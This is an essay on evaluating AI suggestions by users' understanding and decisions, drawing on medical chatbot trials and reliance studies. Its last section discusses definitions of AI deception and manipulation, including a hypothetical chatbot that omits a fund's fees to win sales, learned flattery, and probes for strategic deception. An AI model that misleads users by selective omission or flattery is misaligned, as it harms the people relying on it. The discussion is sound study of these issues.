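# Measuring user understanding, not only accuracy, when evaluating AI suggestions in high-stakes domains

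## Accuracy, understanding and decisions

An AI suggestion is an answer, recommendation, summary or explanation that an AI system gives to a person who then decides what to do. A doctor may get one about a diagnosis, or a policyholder about a claim. Many suggestions now come from large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that are trained on text and run chatbots such as ChatGPT. The simplest way to evaluate suggestions is to check whether they are correct, but evaluators also have to study the people who receive them to find out how the suggestions affect their reasoning and actions. A reader can form a wrong belief or make a worse decision after getting a correct answer, and may avoid harm from a wrong one by catching the mistake.

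### From the answer to its consequences

Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot whether her insurance pays for a cancelled flight. The chatbot answers that it does if she files the claim within 30 days. She reads only the first half of the sentence, believes the insurer will pay no matter what she does, decides to deal with it after the summer, and gets nothing. The answer was accurate, but it arguably misled her, if a misleading output is one that moves a user away from the beliefs or choices she would hold if well informed. An AI's output affects what a user reads, then what she believes and decides, and finally what happens to her. In this case, the problem arose partway through that sequence.

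Each kind of evaluation observes only part of this chain. An output-only test scores the AI's answers without involving users. In the traveller's case, an evaluator would put the question to the chatbot, compare the reply with the policy and mark it right. Logs of what users opened or skipped give some idea of what they read. Comprehension questions assess what users believe, and experiments can record what they decide. Researchers have to follow up with users to learn what happened to them afterwards.

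In medicine, where the literature is largest, few studies seem to go beyond accuracy to examine users' understanding and decisions. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, identified 4,609 peer-reviewed studies from January 2022 to September 2025. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched up to June 2025 for studies that compared clinicians working with and without an LLM, and found ten that met their criteria. The two counts are only roughly comparable because the teams used different criteria.

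According to *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, advanced models match or exceed trained physicians on board examinations in kidney medicine, but that evidence comes from multiple-choice questions. The trial instead used vignettes, short written cases on which participants make a decision, such as diagnosing a patient from symptoms and test results. Of the 97 participants, 53 worked through the cases with AI help and 44 without.

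A group like those 44 provides the unaided baseline, which is how well the same kind of people decide without the AI, using whatever they would normally use. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians without AI help included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 78 of 120 consultations (65%), and physicians with it did so in 105 of 140 (75%). Readers could not tell from the 75% alone whether the AI had helped.

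Understanding is what a user can correctly state, explain, apply or question after receiving a suggestion. Users have to demonstrate it, and saying that they understood doesn't count. The traveller would demonstrate it by saying what happens to a claim filed on day 31.

Reliance is how far a user's decisions follow the AI's advice. It is appropriate when the user follows correct advice and rejects wrong advice, as when a doctor accepts the AI's correct diagnoses and overrules its mistakes. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, such as when a doctor drops her own correct diagnosis for the AI's incorrect one. Under-reliance is rejecting correct advice, such as when she dismisses a valid warning about a drug interaction. These definitions are common, but researchers measure reliance in different ways. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies with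 objective measures and found the constructs still fragmented.

Asking users how much they trust the system is no substitute for observing how they use its suggestions. In *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), 300 people predicted which university students would drop out, with help from a simulated AI that was right in 11 of 15 cases. The participants' reported trust correlated only weakly with how often they went along with the AI.

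Reliance is also hard to detect, because a user who agrees with the AI may have given the same answer without it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore defines the level of reliance as the probability that the decision-maker picks the AI's recommendation when it differs from the human's. To find such cases, experimenters often collect a first answer before they show the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the results into four outcomes: the user keeps a correct answer despite wrong advice, abandons a correct answer for wrong advice, switches from a wrong answer to correct advice, or keeps a wrong answer despite correct advice. Asking for a first answer can itself change behaviour. An earlier experiment suggested that committing to an answer first reduces over-reliance, but in the drop-out task of Spillner and colleagues it increased over-reliance.

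### Why 90% can become 56%

For yes-or-no decisions, simple arithmetic relates the AI's accuracy to the user's, as *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) sets out formally. The user is right when they follow correct advice or override wrong advice.

Take 100 cases in which the AI is right in 90. Its users follow right advice 60% of the time, which gives 54 correct decisions. They follow wrong advice 80% of the time, so of the 10 mistakes they reject 2. In total they decide correctly in 54 + 2 = 56 cases. If *a* is the AI's accuracy, *r* the rate at which users follow right advice and *w* the rate at which they follow wrong advice, the share of correct decisions is

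*a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *w*).

This system would score 90% on a test of its outputs alone, but the people using it make the correct decision only slightly more than half the time. They followed 62 suggestions, and would have done better by choosing which 62 to follow at random, which would have produced about 60 correct decisions.

Over-reliance accounts for only 8 of the 44 errors, even though users accept 80% of the wrong suggestions. In the other 36, users rejected a correct suggestion. A better AI would barely help if *r* and *w* stayed fixed, because each extra percentage point of AI accuracy would add 0.4 points to the users' accuracy. Even a perfect AI would bring them only to 60%.

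| AI right in | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct decisions per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 60% | 80% | 54 + 2 = 56 |
| 100 | 60% | none given | 60 |
| 90 | 80% | 40% | 72 + 6 = 78 |
| 70 | 90% | 20% | 63 + 24 = 87 |

In the last row, users make much better decisions with a clearly worse AI because they can tell when to follow its suggestions. The example simplifies by treating every error as equally serious and holding reliance fixed while the AI changes. Schoeffer and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people tended to over-rely on highly accurate automation and under-rely on weaker automation, so in practice reliance rates would change.

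The rates are invented, and real users seem to err more towards rejecting advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 41,000 judgments from ten datasets, including skin-cancer diagnosis and the detection of faked videos. When people's first answer conflicted with the AI's, they adopted right advice in 34% of cases and rejected wrong advice in 80%. These rates cover only disagreements, so they can't be put directly into the formula. Since the AI was right 77% of the time, people lost considerable accuracy by rejecting its advice so often.

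Using the same data, Berger and colleagues calculated that accuracy would be 4.45 percentage points higher than with AI advice if a person and the AI judged each case independently and a second person broke any tie. The AI would not need to improve, but a second person would have to judge between 22% and 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

When a task has more than two options, rejecting a wrong answer doesn't tell the user which one is right. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 classes. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. Their AI is right only 10% of the time, but both can tell perfectly when it is. If they accept only its correct answers, Avery reaches 82% and Blake 55%. Blake relies on the AI flawlessly and is still wrong in nearly half the cases. A reliance score therefore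 can't replace a measure of decision quality, or vice versa.

### Correct, well reasoned, and able to do it again

An evaluator might want the user to make a correct decision, or to make it for good reasons, or she might care most about whether the user can decide well later without help. Success on one of these is weak evidence about the others.

Schoeffer and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which decision accuracy doesn't reflect how well users tell an AI's correct suggestions from its mistakes. The AI is right in 70 of 100 cases, and designers test two kinds of explanation on its users. With the first, users follow 30 suggestions, all correct, and reject the other 70, including all 30 of the AI's mistakes. With the second, they follow 90 suggestions, including all 30 mistakes, and reject 10 correct ones. Both groups make 60 correct decisions, so the explanations would seem equally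 good if a study reported only accuracy, even though only the first group rejected any of the AI's mistakes.

Researchers disagree about what counts as a good reason to follow an AI's advice. Fok and Weld object to judging reliance by its outcome. Two loan applications may be identical on paper and receive the same AI advice, but if only one borrower defaults, following the advice counts as "appropriate" in one case and "inappropriate" in the other. They prefer to judge the strategy, so that relying on the AI is appropriate when people should expect it to do better than they would themselves. By this standard, someone who is right 60% of the time should defer to an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong.

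This seems right about whom to believe. But someone who defers because of a track record has a good reason to accept the answer and may still not understand the case. Fok and Weld themselves note that a policy based only on past performance can never beat the better party working alone, since it ignores the details of each case. Such a policy also would not help a doctor explain a treatment to a patient. Agreement may make matters worse. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people can scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion.

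A user may make a decision for excellent reasons and still learn nothing from it. Fok and Weld illustrate a useful explanation with a maze that has the route drawn in. The user has to say whether a way out exists, and checking the drawn route is far quicker than finding one. She answers correctly and knows why, but she did not have to get better at mazes to do so. A user can also learn without deciding well. For example, a student who gets a hint instead of the solution may get today's problem wrong but solve next week's.

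Lee (2026) similarly argues in *From Accuracy to Readiness* that people can perform well in a study by copying the AI's outputs, a habit that fails when the AI or the cases change. Lee proposes measuring outcomes, reliance, harm and learning separately.

Users also have to learn when to believe a given system, and for that they need to find out how their decisions turned out. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with LLM assistants that had a record of either always arguing for the right answer or always arguing for the wrong one. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers count the two assistants as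 equally persuasive. Someone who takes an AI's advice on a pension may wait decades for feedback.

### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compares people working with AI to people alone and AI alone, using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores in units of standard deviation. On average, people with AI performed better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

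Humans and AI together did better than either alone when the humans were stronger than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the two together with 69%. For bird pictures, the figures were 81%, 73% and 90%. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

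Most of those systems predate today's chatbots, but newer studies show the same pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for only generative AI, using AI agents to search for studies and extract data. Across 420 papers, human-AI combinations again outperformed humans alone (*g* = 0.53). In the much smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI by itself, combinations again performed worse than the better of the two (*g* = −0.35, or −0.20 without outlying experiments). Explanations had made no significant difference in 2024, but in the newer studies they were associated with larger gains over humans alone, though this analysis was exploratory. The estimates don't support firm conclusions about learning or skill retention.

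Syntheses within medicine are less settled. Wang and colleagues found that LLM help raised combined diagnosis and management scores by 4.88 percentage points, but the estimate rests on two studies, and their predicted range for a new setting is −32 to +41. In cancer radiology, *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pooled 23 studies and found clinicians slightly more accurate with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. Combining human and AI judgments can still improve accuracy. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study that pooled separate human and AI diagnoses on more than 2,100 vignettes, so nobody had to decide whether to take advice. It reports that the mixed groups beat both doctors and AI systems alone because the two make different kinds of error.

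The averages could be read as a case for leaving the human out where that is possible, as it might be for a hospital reading scans. But the traveller with the cancelled flight has to decide for herself whether to file a claim, and for people in her position, comparison with the unaided baseline shows whether the AI helped. The AI's score alone is still useful because it shows how much correct advice never made it into a decision. An Oxford trial of LLMs with members of the public measured this gap directly.

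## How correct answers are lost between the model and the user

A growing number of people describe their symptoms to a chatbot before they see a doctor. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial to test whether this helps them. They registered the trial's design and main analysis before collecting any data. They also kept the conversations, which makes it possible to see where the correct answers were lost.

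They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each one or two of ten vignettes about an everyday health problem. The underlying conditions ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (a bleed around the brain). Three groups each used a different LLM: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 answers.

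For each vignette, participants first chose the healthcare service they needed, from five options ranging from self-care to an ambulance. They then explained why, naming every medical condition they considered relevant. Three doctors had revised the vignettes until they all agreed on the right service. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions, and a participant's explanation counted as correct if it included at least one of them. Bean and colleagues treat this explanation as a measure of the understanding behind the decision. It is a limited measure, because someone can write "gallstones" without knowing what gallstones do, but it separates people's reasons from their choices.

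### From 95% to under 35%

The researchers first gave the full vignettes and both questions directly to the models, which named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. The researchers then searched the real conversations for relevant conditions, and finally checked what participants wrote down.

| | Model alone named a relevant condition | Model mentioned one in conversation | User named one in the final answer |
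|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

Out of every 100 cases, about 26 correct answers never appeared in the conversation, and at least another 34 were on the user's screen but not in the final answer. The second figure is net, since some participants may have named a condition that the chatbot never mentioned.

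The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the LLM users, which implies that the control group named one in a little under half of cases. Participants in both groups earned £2.25 for playing a patient, and they may not have tried as hard as people who are in pain. That could lower all the scores, but because the pay was the same, it doesn't easily explain why the LLM users did worse.

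The models alone chose the right service in 56.3% of cases. Their users did so in fewer than 44.2%, which was not significantly different from the control group. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. The chatbot users gave worse reasons than the control group but made about equally good choices, so a trial that recorded only the choices would have found no difference between them.

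### What the model never heard

The gap between 95% and roughly 69% arose partly because the models received less information in the conversations. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and vignette. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information that the model needed to identify the condition. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked.

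The vignettes, like a real patient's life, contained details about lifestyle and medical history that had no bearing on the problem. Participants had to work out which details mattered, so leaving out relevant ones wasn't really carelessness. Doctors learn to conduct interviews because patients often can't tell what matters. Several participants also narrowed the conversation by asking closed questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress.

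The models also made mistakes. In two transcripts, the model first gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones when the user supplied more details. In two others, it focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, a model recommended calling both a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency line.

Small differences in wording could also matter a great deal. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage to GPT-4o in similar messages, with no way of knowing that their choice of adjective might matter. One reported suddenly developing the "worst headache ever", with a stiff neck and an aversion to light, and GPT-4o told them to go to the emergency room, as The New York Times reported in *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). The other called it a "terrible headache".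 According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, GPT-4o suggested that it might be a migraine and recommended rest in a dark, quiet room, which could have been fatal for a real patient.

### What the user didn't take away

The larger loss came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7% of these were correct, which is only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

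Participants could have scored much higher by listing every condition the chatbot suggested. The question asked for all relevant conditions and did not penalize wrong ones, so they would have been marked correct whenever the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition, or about 69% of the time. Copying the suggestions would not have improved their understanding, but the 69% shows how often a relevant condition was available to them.

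The transcripts and comments suggest some reasons why people chose badly. A list of two or three possible conditions is useful to someone who can tell them apart, but most participants had little basis for doing so. Two of them seem to have judged the chatbot as they would a person, and one remarked that "the AI seemed pretty confident". In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, a family doctor who worked on the trial writes that participants did not always notice the right diagnosis or remember it when they came to answer. The final answers alone don't show whether someone missed the right diagnosis, forgot it or rejected it. A chatbot could repeat its main point at the end to help people who forget, but that would do little for people who read it and didn't believe it.

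One participant in the trial appears to have deliberately held back a symptom and used it later to test the model's suggestions, and others steered the conversation away from mistakes. Lay users can evidently catch errors, although most participants had no particular method for doing so.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

Trials with hundreds of people are slow and expensive, so developers would like a cheaper test that predicts their results. Such a test would be useful even if it scored every model 30 points too high, as long as it showed which medical problems users would struggle with. Bean and colleagues tried two common candidates.

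The first was MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. The researchers selected 236 questions about the conditions in their vignettes and compared each model's score on a topic with the performance of the people who used that model. The exam score was higher in all 30 comparisons for naming conditions and in 26 for choosing a service. In several cases, a model answered more than 80% of the exam questions correctly while fewer than 20% of its users got the vignette right. The exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with the users' results, so they were of little use for predicting where users would have problems.

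The second candidate was a simulated user, played by GPT-4o. It received each vignette with instructions to act as a patient without medical knowledge, use everyday language and not invent symptoms. It then consulted one of the three LLMs and answered the same two questions. Across 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right service 57.3% of the time, both well above the human participants' rates.

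The researchers fitted a regression line for each model and each question to see whether the simulation at least showed which vignettes were harder. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients did ten percentage points better on one vignette than on another, real people did too. A slope of 0 would mean the simulated scores did not help predict how real people's scores differed between vignettes.

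| Users of | Slope for choosing the service | Slope for naming a condition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

Each line is based on only ten vignettes, so the margins of error are wide and there could still be a modest relationship. But all of the slopes are far from 1, and for naming conditions they are near or below zero. The simulated patients were also much too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and vignette, either all ten chose the right service or all ten chose a wrong one.

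This is evidence against one kind of simulated user, built on a 2024 model with a single prompt. A simulation that copied how real people leave things out might do better, but its developers would need human data to check.

### Are the results out of date?

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and the obvious objection is that far stronger models have appeared since. They accept that newer models are likely to score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether users would benefit.

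More medical knowledge alone probably wouldn't help the models much with naming conditions, since they already did this in 95% of cases when they had the whole vignette. They had more room to improve in choosing the service. Newer models might also ask better questions, suggest fewer wrong conditions or put the important point first, and any of these could reduce the losses substantially. These changes affect how the conversation goes, so researchers need human participants to measure their effect.

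The family doctor writing for Gavi responds to the objection by saying that studies of newer versions in triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, suggest the same problems remain. But triage tests that measure only the AI's output can't show whether users still lose the correct advice.

A trial in China comes closer to a replication. Its registry entry, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, gives an enrolment of 6,360 people and study dates of April to July 2025. According to Syfrah, a website that lists clinical trials, participants read one of 48 vignettes, guessed up to three causes and chose a level of care. They then used either the Chinese LLM DeepSeek or a search engine, and answered again. The first answers let the researchers measure reliance, which Bean and colleagues could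 not.

One of the trial's exclusion rules could distort the comparison. According to Veeva's copy of the registry entry, the researchers exclude search-engine users who finish in under three minutes and LLM users who finish in under six. If quick LLM users are the ones who skim the chatbot's replies, the rule removes some of the people most likely to miss a correct answer.

Out-of-date models are a problem throughout medical research on LLMs. In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) mapped 11,628 records published between January 2023 and June 2026. Only 296 (2.5%) were what they call trial-grade, meaning randomised, controlled or prospective, and 84 were randomised controlled trials. Among papers that named a model in the title or abstract, the median time from the release of the newest model named to the paper's publication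 was 21 months for randomised trials and three months for preprints.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the lag in randomised trials to the choice of model rather than the time that trials take. They found that 62% of the randomised trials had tested a model family that its developer no longer updates, compared with 16% of the preprints. GPT-3.5 and the original ChatGPT accounted for much of this. Among papers that named a family still in development, randomised trials lagged no further behind than other studies. If that is right, researchers could shorten the lag without running trials faster, by committing to use the newest model available when they register a trial or by designing the trial so that they can swap the model.

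The evidence for this explanation is weaker than it looks. Only 22 randomised trials named a model family still in development. The method also assigns each paper the most recent version of the family available when the paper came out. If a team tested an early version of GPT-4 and took two years to publish, the method would record a later version and miss most of the delay. A slow trial can also begin with a current model and end with a discontinued one. Model choice probably explains a good part of the lag, but slow publication also contributes. The Oxford trial was published in the journal 16 months after data collection ended.

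### Getting the model to ask

Users may not know what to mention, so several teams have tried having the model interview them. Interviewing addresses the first of the two losses, and some of the teams' results are more recent than the Oxford trial. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) attributes the drop in the Oxford trial largely to incomplete or misrepresented information from lay users, although more of the correct answers were lost after the chatbot had given them.

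*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models ask questions by default. The paper uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a vague or misleading first complaint and a description that a clinician could act on. Most tests of medical LLMs skip this stage because they start with a case that an expert has already written up. One of the paper's cases opens with a patient who is vomiting and suspects food poisoning. It emerges only later that the patient has diabetes and has skipped an insulin injection, which makes a life-threatening complication possible.

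When the researchers sent this opening message to ChatGPT in July 2026, it replied with a long list of advice about sipping fluids and eating bland food, followed by warning signs. It asked about existing medical conditions only at the end. A patient who stopped reading early would have seen a harmless explanation and no reason to mention their diabetes.

For the main test, the team ran four scripted cases through models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Without special instructions, in 9 of 12 first replies the models gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. The team then added a short instruction to ask the most urgent questions first and to write a summary that the patient could read to a clinician. With it, none of the 12 first replies gave such early advice, and the models wrote the summary in 10 of 12 conversations, compared with none before.

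A fixed script reveals the important facts whether or not the model asks for them. The researchers therefore repeated two of the cases with a simulated patient who answered only the questions it was asked. In the vomiting case, the diabetes came up before the scripted disclosure in one of three runs without the instruction and in none of the three with it. With so few runs, this difference means little, but the instruction didn't solve the problem. With it, the models asked questions earlier but still missed the most important one. All of them recognised the danger once they learned about the skipped insulin. Because no human users took part, the experiment shows what models ask and in what order, but not what patients would understand.

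Breda and colleagues at Google tested interviewing on a much larger scale and with people's own symptoms. They randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to five versions of a chatbot. One let the user lead the conversation, and the other four asked for more information before listing possible diagnoses. For the participants who had received a diagnosis from a healthcare provider, the researchers counted a list as correct if that diagnosis was among its top five. The four interviewing versions were on average 27.6% more accurate than the user-led one. Accuracy did not differ significantly between chatbots that followed the standard questions doctors learn and those that chose their own.

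This is good evidence that interviews can reduce the first loss. But the score measures the accuracy of the chatbot's list, and the researchers did not test how participants interpreted that list. A list of five diagnoses is more likely to include the correct one than a shorter list, but it also gives the user more to choose from, and people in the Oxford trial had trouble choosing from an average of 2.21.

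Users seem to like being asked for more context. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 130 people discussed their own health questions with two chatbots in random order, one of which actively sought more context. Participants found the context-seeking chatbot more helpful and better tailored to their situation. In earlier interviews, people had valued such questions even when they delayed the answer by several turns. These are ratings of the experience, and the participants in the Oxford trial who trusted a confident chatbot might have given good ratings too.

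*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), from another Google team, compared two chatbots for people who wanted to prepare for a doctor's appointment. One had minimal instructions, and the other followed a set structure in which it gathered context, explained what to expect, answered questions, suggested topics to raise and wrote a summary. Both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so any difference came from the instructions. The analysis covers 866 conversations with 802 adults in the United States between November 2025 and May 2026.

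Clinicians who didn't know the study design rated 272 of the completed conversations. They judged the preparation comprehensive in 67.2% of conversations with the structured chatbot and 50.6% of those with the control chatbot, and found no significant difference in safety. In surveys after 460 conversations, 73.8% of participants who used the structured chatbot said they felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of the control group. They were also more likely to be confident they knew what to ask (81.4% compared with 67.1%).

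Neither measure tests understanding. The clinicians assessed what the chatbot wrote, and the participants reported how they felt. Nobody asked the participants to explain what they had learned, or to say which questions they should ask the doctor and why. Tan and colleagues found no significant correlation between the clinicians' ratings and the participants' answers, so one measure could not stand in for the other. However, they tested only whether the correlations exceeded 0.30, a moderate level, and could have missed weaker ones, so their conclusion that the two measures are independent is too strong.

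The trial's closest measure of what people did with the advice was a survey 14 days later. Only 59 respondents had seen a clinician by then. Of these, 33 of the 46 who had used the structured chatbot (72%) said they had raised the topics they had prepared, as did 9 of the 13 in the control group (69%). The groups are too small to show whether feeling better prepared changed what patients said to their doctors.

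## What makes an output misleading

Whether the chatbots in the Oxford trial misled their users depends on what "misled" means. Most conversations contained a correct answer, and nothing suggests that the models were trying to deceive anyone, but many users probably ended up with a worse idea of what was wrong than they would have had without the AI. Evaluators could disagree about the same transcripts depending on whether they look for false statements, an intention to deceive or an effect on users.

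### Falsity, intention and effect

The simplest definition is that an output is misleading if it is false. *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) discusses a version by Evans and colleagues (2021), who want AI systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that a current system should have recognised as too likely to be false. Evaluators can test for these by examining only the output.

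Such a test misses true statements that mislead, like the answer about the cancelled flight. In one of Tarsney's examples, a politician says that some people may have to pay higher taxes under her plan, when she knows that everyone will. In another, a car manufacturer advertises a safety award without mentioning that a competitor won one from a more credible organisation. Evans and colleagues suggest that users could protect themselves by asking a truthful AI whether an impartial auditor would call its last statement misleading. Tarsney thinks this is useful but not enough, because people who read an advertisement can't ask it anything and unwary users may not think to ask. The traveller, for example, had no follow-up questions because she thought she had her answer.

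Philosophers have traditionally defined deception as intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief that the deceiver does not hold. Ward and colleagues (2023) formalised this for AI in structural causal games, which are diagrams of how the choices of several agents affect each other and the world. Nobody can observe an AI's intentions directly, so they define intention through behaviour. As *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) summarises the definition, an agent intends an outcome if it would not mind acting differently if that outcome were guaranteed anyway.

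The same paper illustrates this with a game between a defender, who is usually strong but occasionally weak, and an attacker, who can't see which. The defender's best policy is to defend every time, because the attacker takes this as a sign of strength and stays away. If the attacker were never going to attack, whatever the defender did, the defender would switch to the honest policy of retreating when weak. By this definition, the defender intended to keep the attacker away, because that was its reason for defending every time.

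Tarsney calls a statement misleading if it is either deceptive or manipulative, and defines both by the statement's effect on the user, regardless of the AI's intentions. A statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move the user's beliefs about that question further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal conditions". It is manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move her behaviour further from what she would endorse under the same conditions.

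A person is in semi-ideal conditions if she has been presented with all available information relevant to a question or choice and has had enough time to think, given its difficulty. "Available" means available to humanity as a whole, for example on the public internet. Tarsney doesn't assume that she reasons well or draws the right conclusions, because evaluators have to be able to put real people in these conditions, or close to them, and see what they think. The definition also concerns what she would endorse for her actual, less informed self. Since she already has all the available information, she has no reason to look for more, but she might still advise her actual self to do so before investing.

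Tarsney uses the addressee's own informed view as the standard because a standard based on what people ought to believe would invite paternalism. It would let an AI conceal evidence about vaccine side effects to promote the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe.

In the work in progress *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, Thormann objects that such definitions do not separate deception from error. He imagines an LLM that has learned from internet forums the false claim that a seahorse emoji exists. When a user asks about it, the LLM says it exists and links to a forum, which convinces the user. This meets Tarsney's definition of a deceptive statement, although the LLM answered in line with what it had learned. Hallucinations, which are falsehoods an LLM produces incidentally, can also meet the definition, as can flattery a model has learned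 from user ratings.

Thormann instead defines strategic deception using simpler counterparts of belief and desire, which are internal states that jointly steer behaviour and can combine in different ways. Even a thermostat has them in a very limited form, as a temperature reading and a target. A system strategically deceives someone if it causes them to believe something false while internally representing the truth, and does so because it has the counterpart of a desire for them to hold that belief and represents its behaviour as a way to achieve this. A thermostat can't do this because it has no states about what anyone believes.

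To apply this definition, evaluators would have to examine the model's internal activity. Researchers already train small classifiers, called probes, to detect from this activity whether an LLM is processing a true or a false statement. Thormann proposes using probes to test whether a model represents the false belief that its answer will cause, then altering that representation to see whether the model gets worse at deceiving. He thinks the existing evidence is not enough to show that LLMs deceive in this sense.

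Thormann and Tarsney disagree less than it seems. Thormann points out that Tarsney defines deceptive statements rather than deception, and agrees that a persuasive system can be dangerous whatever goes on inside it. Someone who loses money because of a false answer is harmed whether the AI hallucinated it or meant to deceive. The cause matters more to developers, who would fix a gap in a model's knowledge differently from a tendency to deceive. Thormann also argues that a system capable of strategic deception is more likely to succeed because it can adapt to its audience. For evaluations of what users understand, it seems clearest to call an output "misleading" based on its effect and to make any claim about intention separately.

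### A true statement about a fund

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that "this fund returned 8% last year" and doesn't mention fees. The figure is correct, but the fund charges about 2% a year, so investors kept about 6%. The user compares it with an index fund that returned 7% after fees and wrongly concludes that she would have earned more with the 8% fund.

A fact-checker would find no errors if a chatbot described a fund accurately but left out its fee. To test for intention in Ward and colleagues' sense, an evaluator could check whether the chatbot mentions the fee to customers who are certain to buy the fund anyway. If it does, it was probably leaving the fee out for other customers to win the sale. A chatbot that merely repeats an incomplete factsheet would leave the fee out for both groups.

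To apply Tarsney's definition, the evaluator asks the user how likely it is that investors in the 8% fund did better than those in the index fund. Say she answers 50% before the chatbot's statement and 80% after it, but 0% when she sees both funds' fees and has time to compare them. The statement is misleading because it moved her estimate from 50 to 80 points away from her informed view. If it also leads her to buy the 8% fund, which she would consider the worse choice with the fees in front of her, it is manipulative as well.

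| Account | What an evaluator has to find out | Verdict on the fund statement |
|---|---|---|
| Falsity | Whether the statement is true | Not misleading |
| Intention (Ward and colleagues) | Whether the AI would answer differently if the user's response were already settled | Depends on why the AI left out the fee |
| Internal states (Thormann) | Whether the AI represents the truth and aims at a false belief | Depends on what happens inside the model |
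| Effect (Tarsney) | What users believe or choose before the statement, after it and when well informed | Misleading for this user, on this question |

The verdict in the last row applies only to the question the evaluator asked. If the user had wanted to know whether the fund made or lost money last year, the same sentence would have made her belief more accurate. An evaluator therefore needs to know what people will use an answer for before testing whether it misleads them.

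### What an effect-based test has to settle

Tarsney describes how one could measure misleadingness directly, by recording people's beliefs or choices without the AI, after they see its output, and under the best available approximation of semi-ideal conditions. He considers this unrealistic at scale because evaluating a single model would take at least thousands of hours of human work, and companies can cheaply produce many customised versions of each model. The task is more manageable for one product that answers a narrow range of questions, such as a bank's assistant for choosing funds, but the evaluator still has to make several decisions that the definition leaves open.

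One question is whose beliefs to measure. Suppose 100 people read the sentence about the fund and then estimate what its investors kept after fees. Of them, 90 know about the 2% fee and 10 do not.

| Readers | Estimate before | Estimate after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 who know the fee | 3% | 6% | 3 points | 0 points |
| 10 who don't | 5% | 8% | 1 point | 2 points |

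The average error falls from 2.8 points to 0.2, so the sentence would look very informative in a study that reported only the average. But it misled the ten readers who didn't know about the fee, and they are probably the least experienced investors. Tarsney's phrase "tends to" does not settle whether this matters, because the sentence tends to inform readers in general but tends to mislead beginners.

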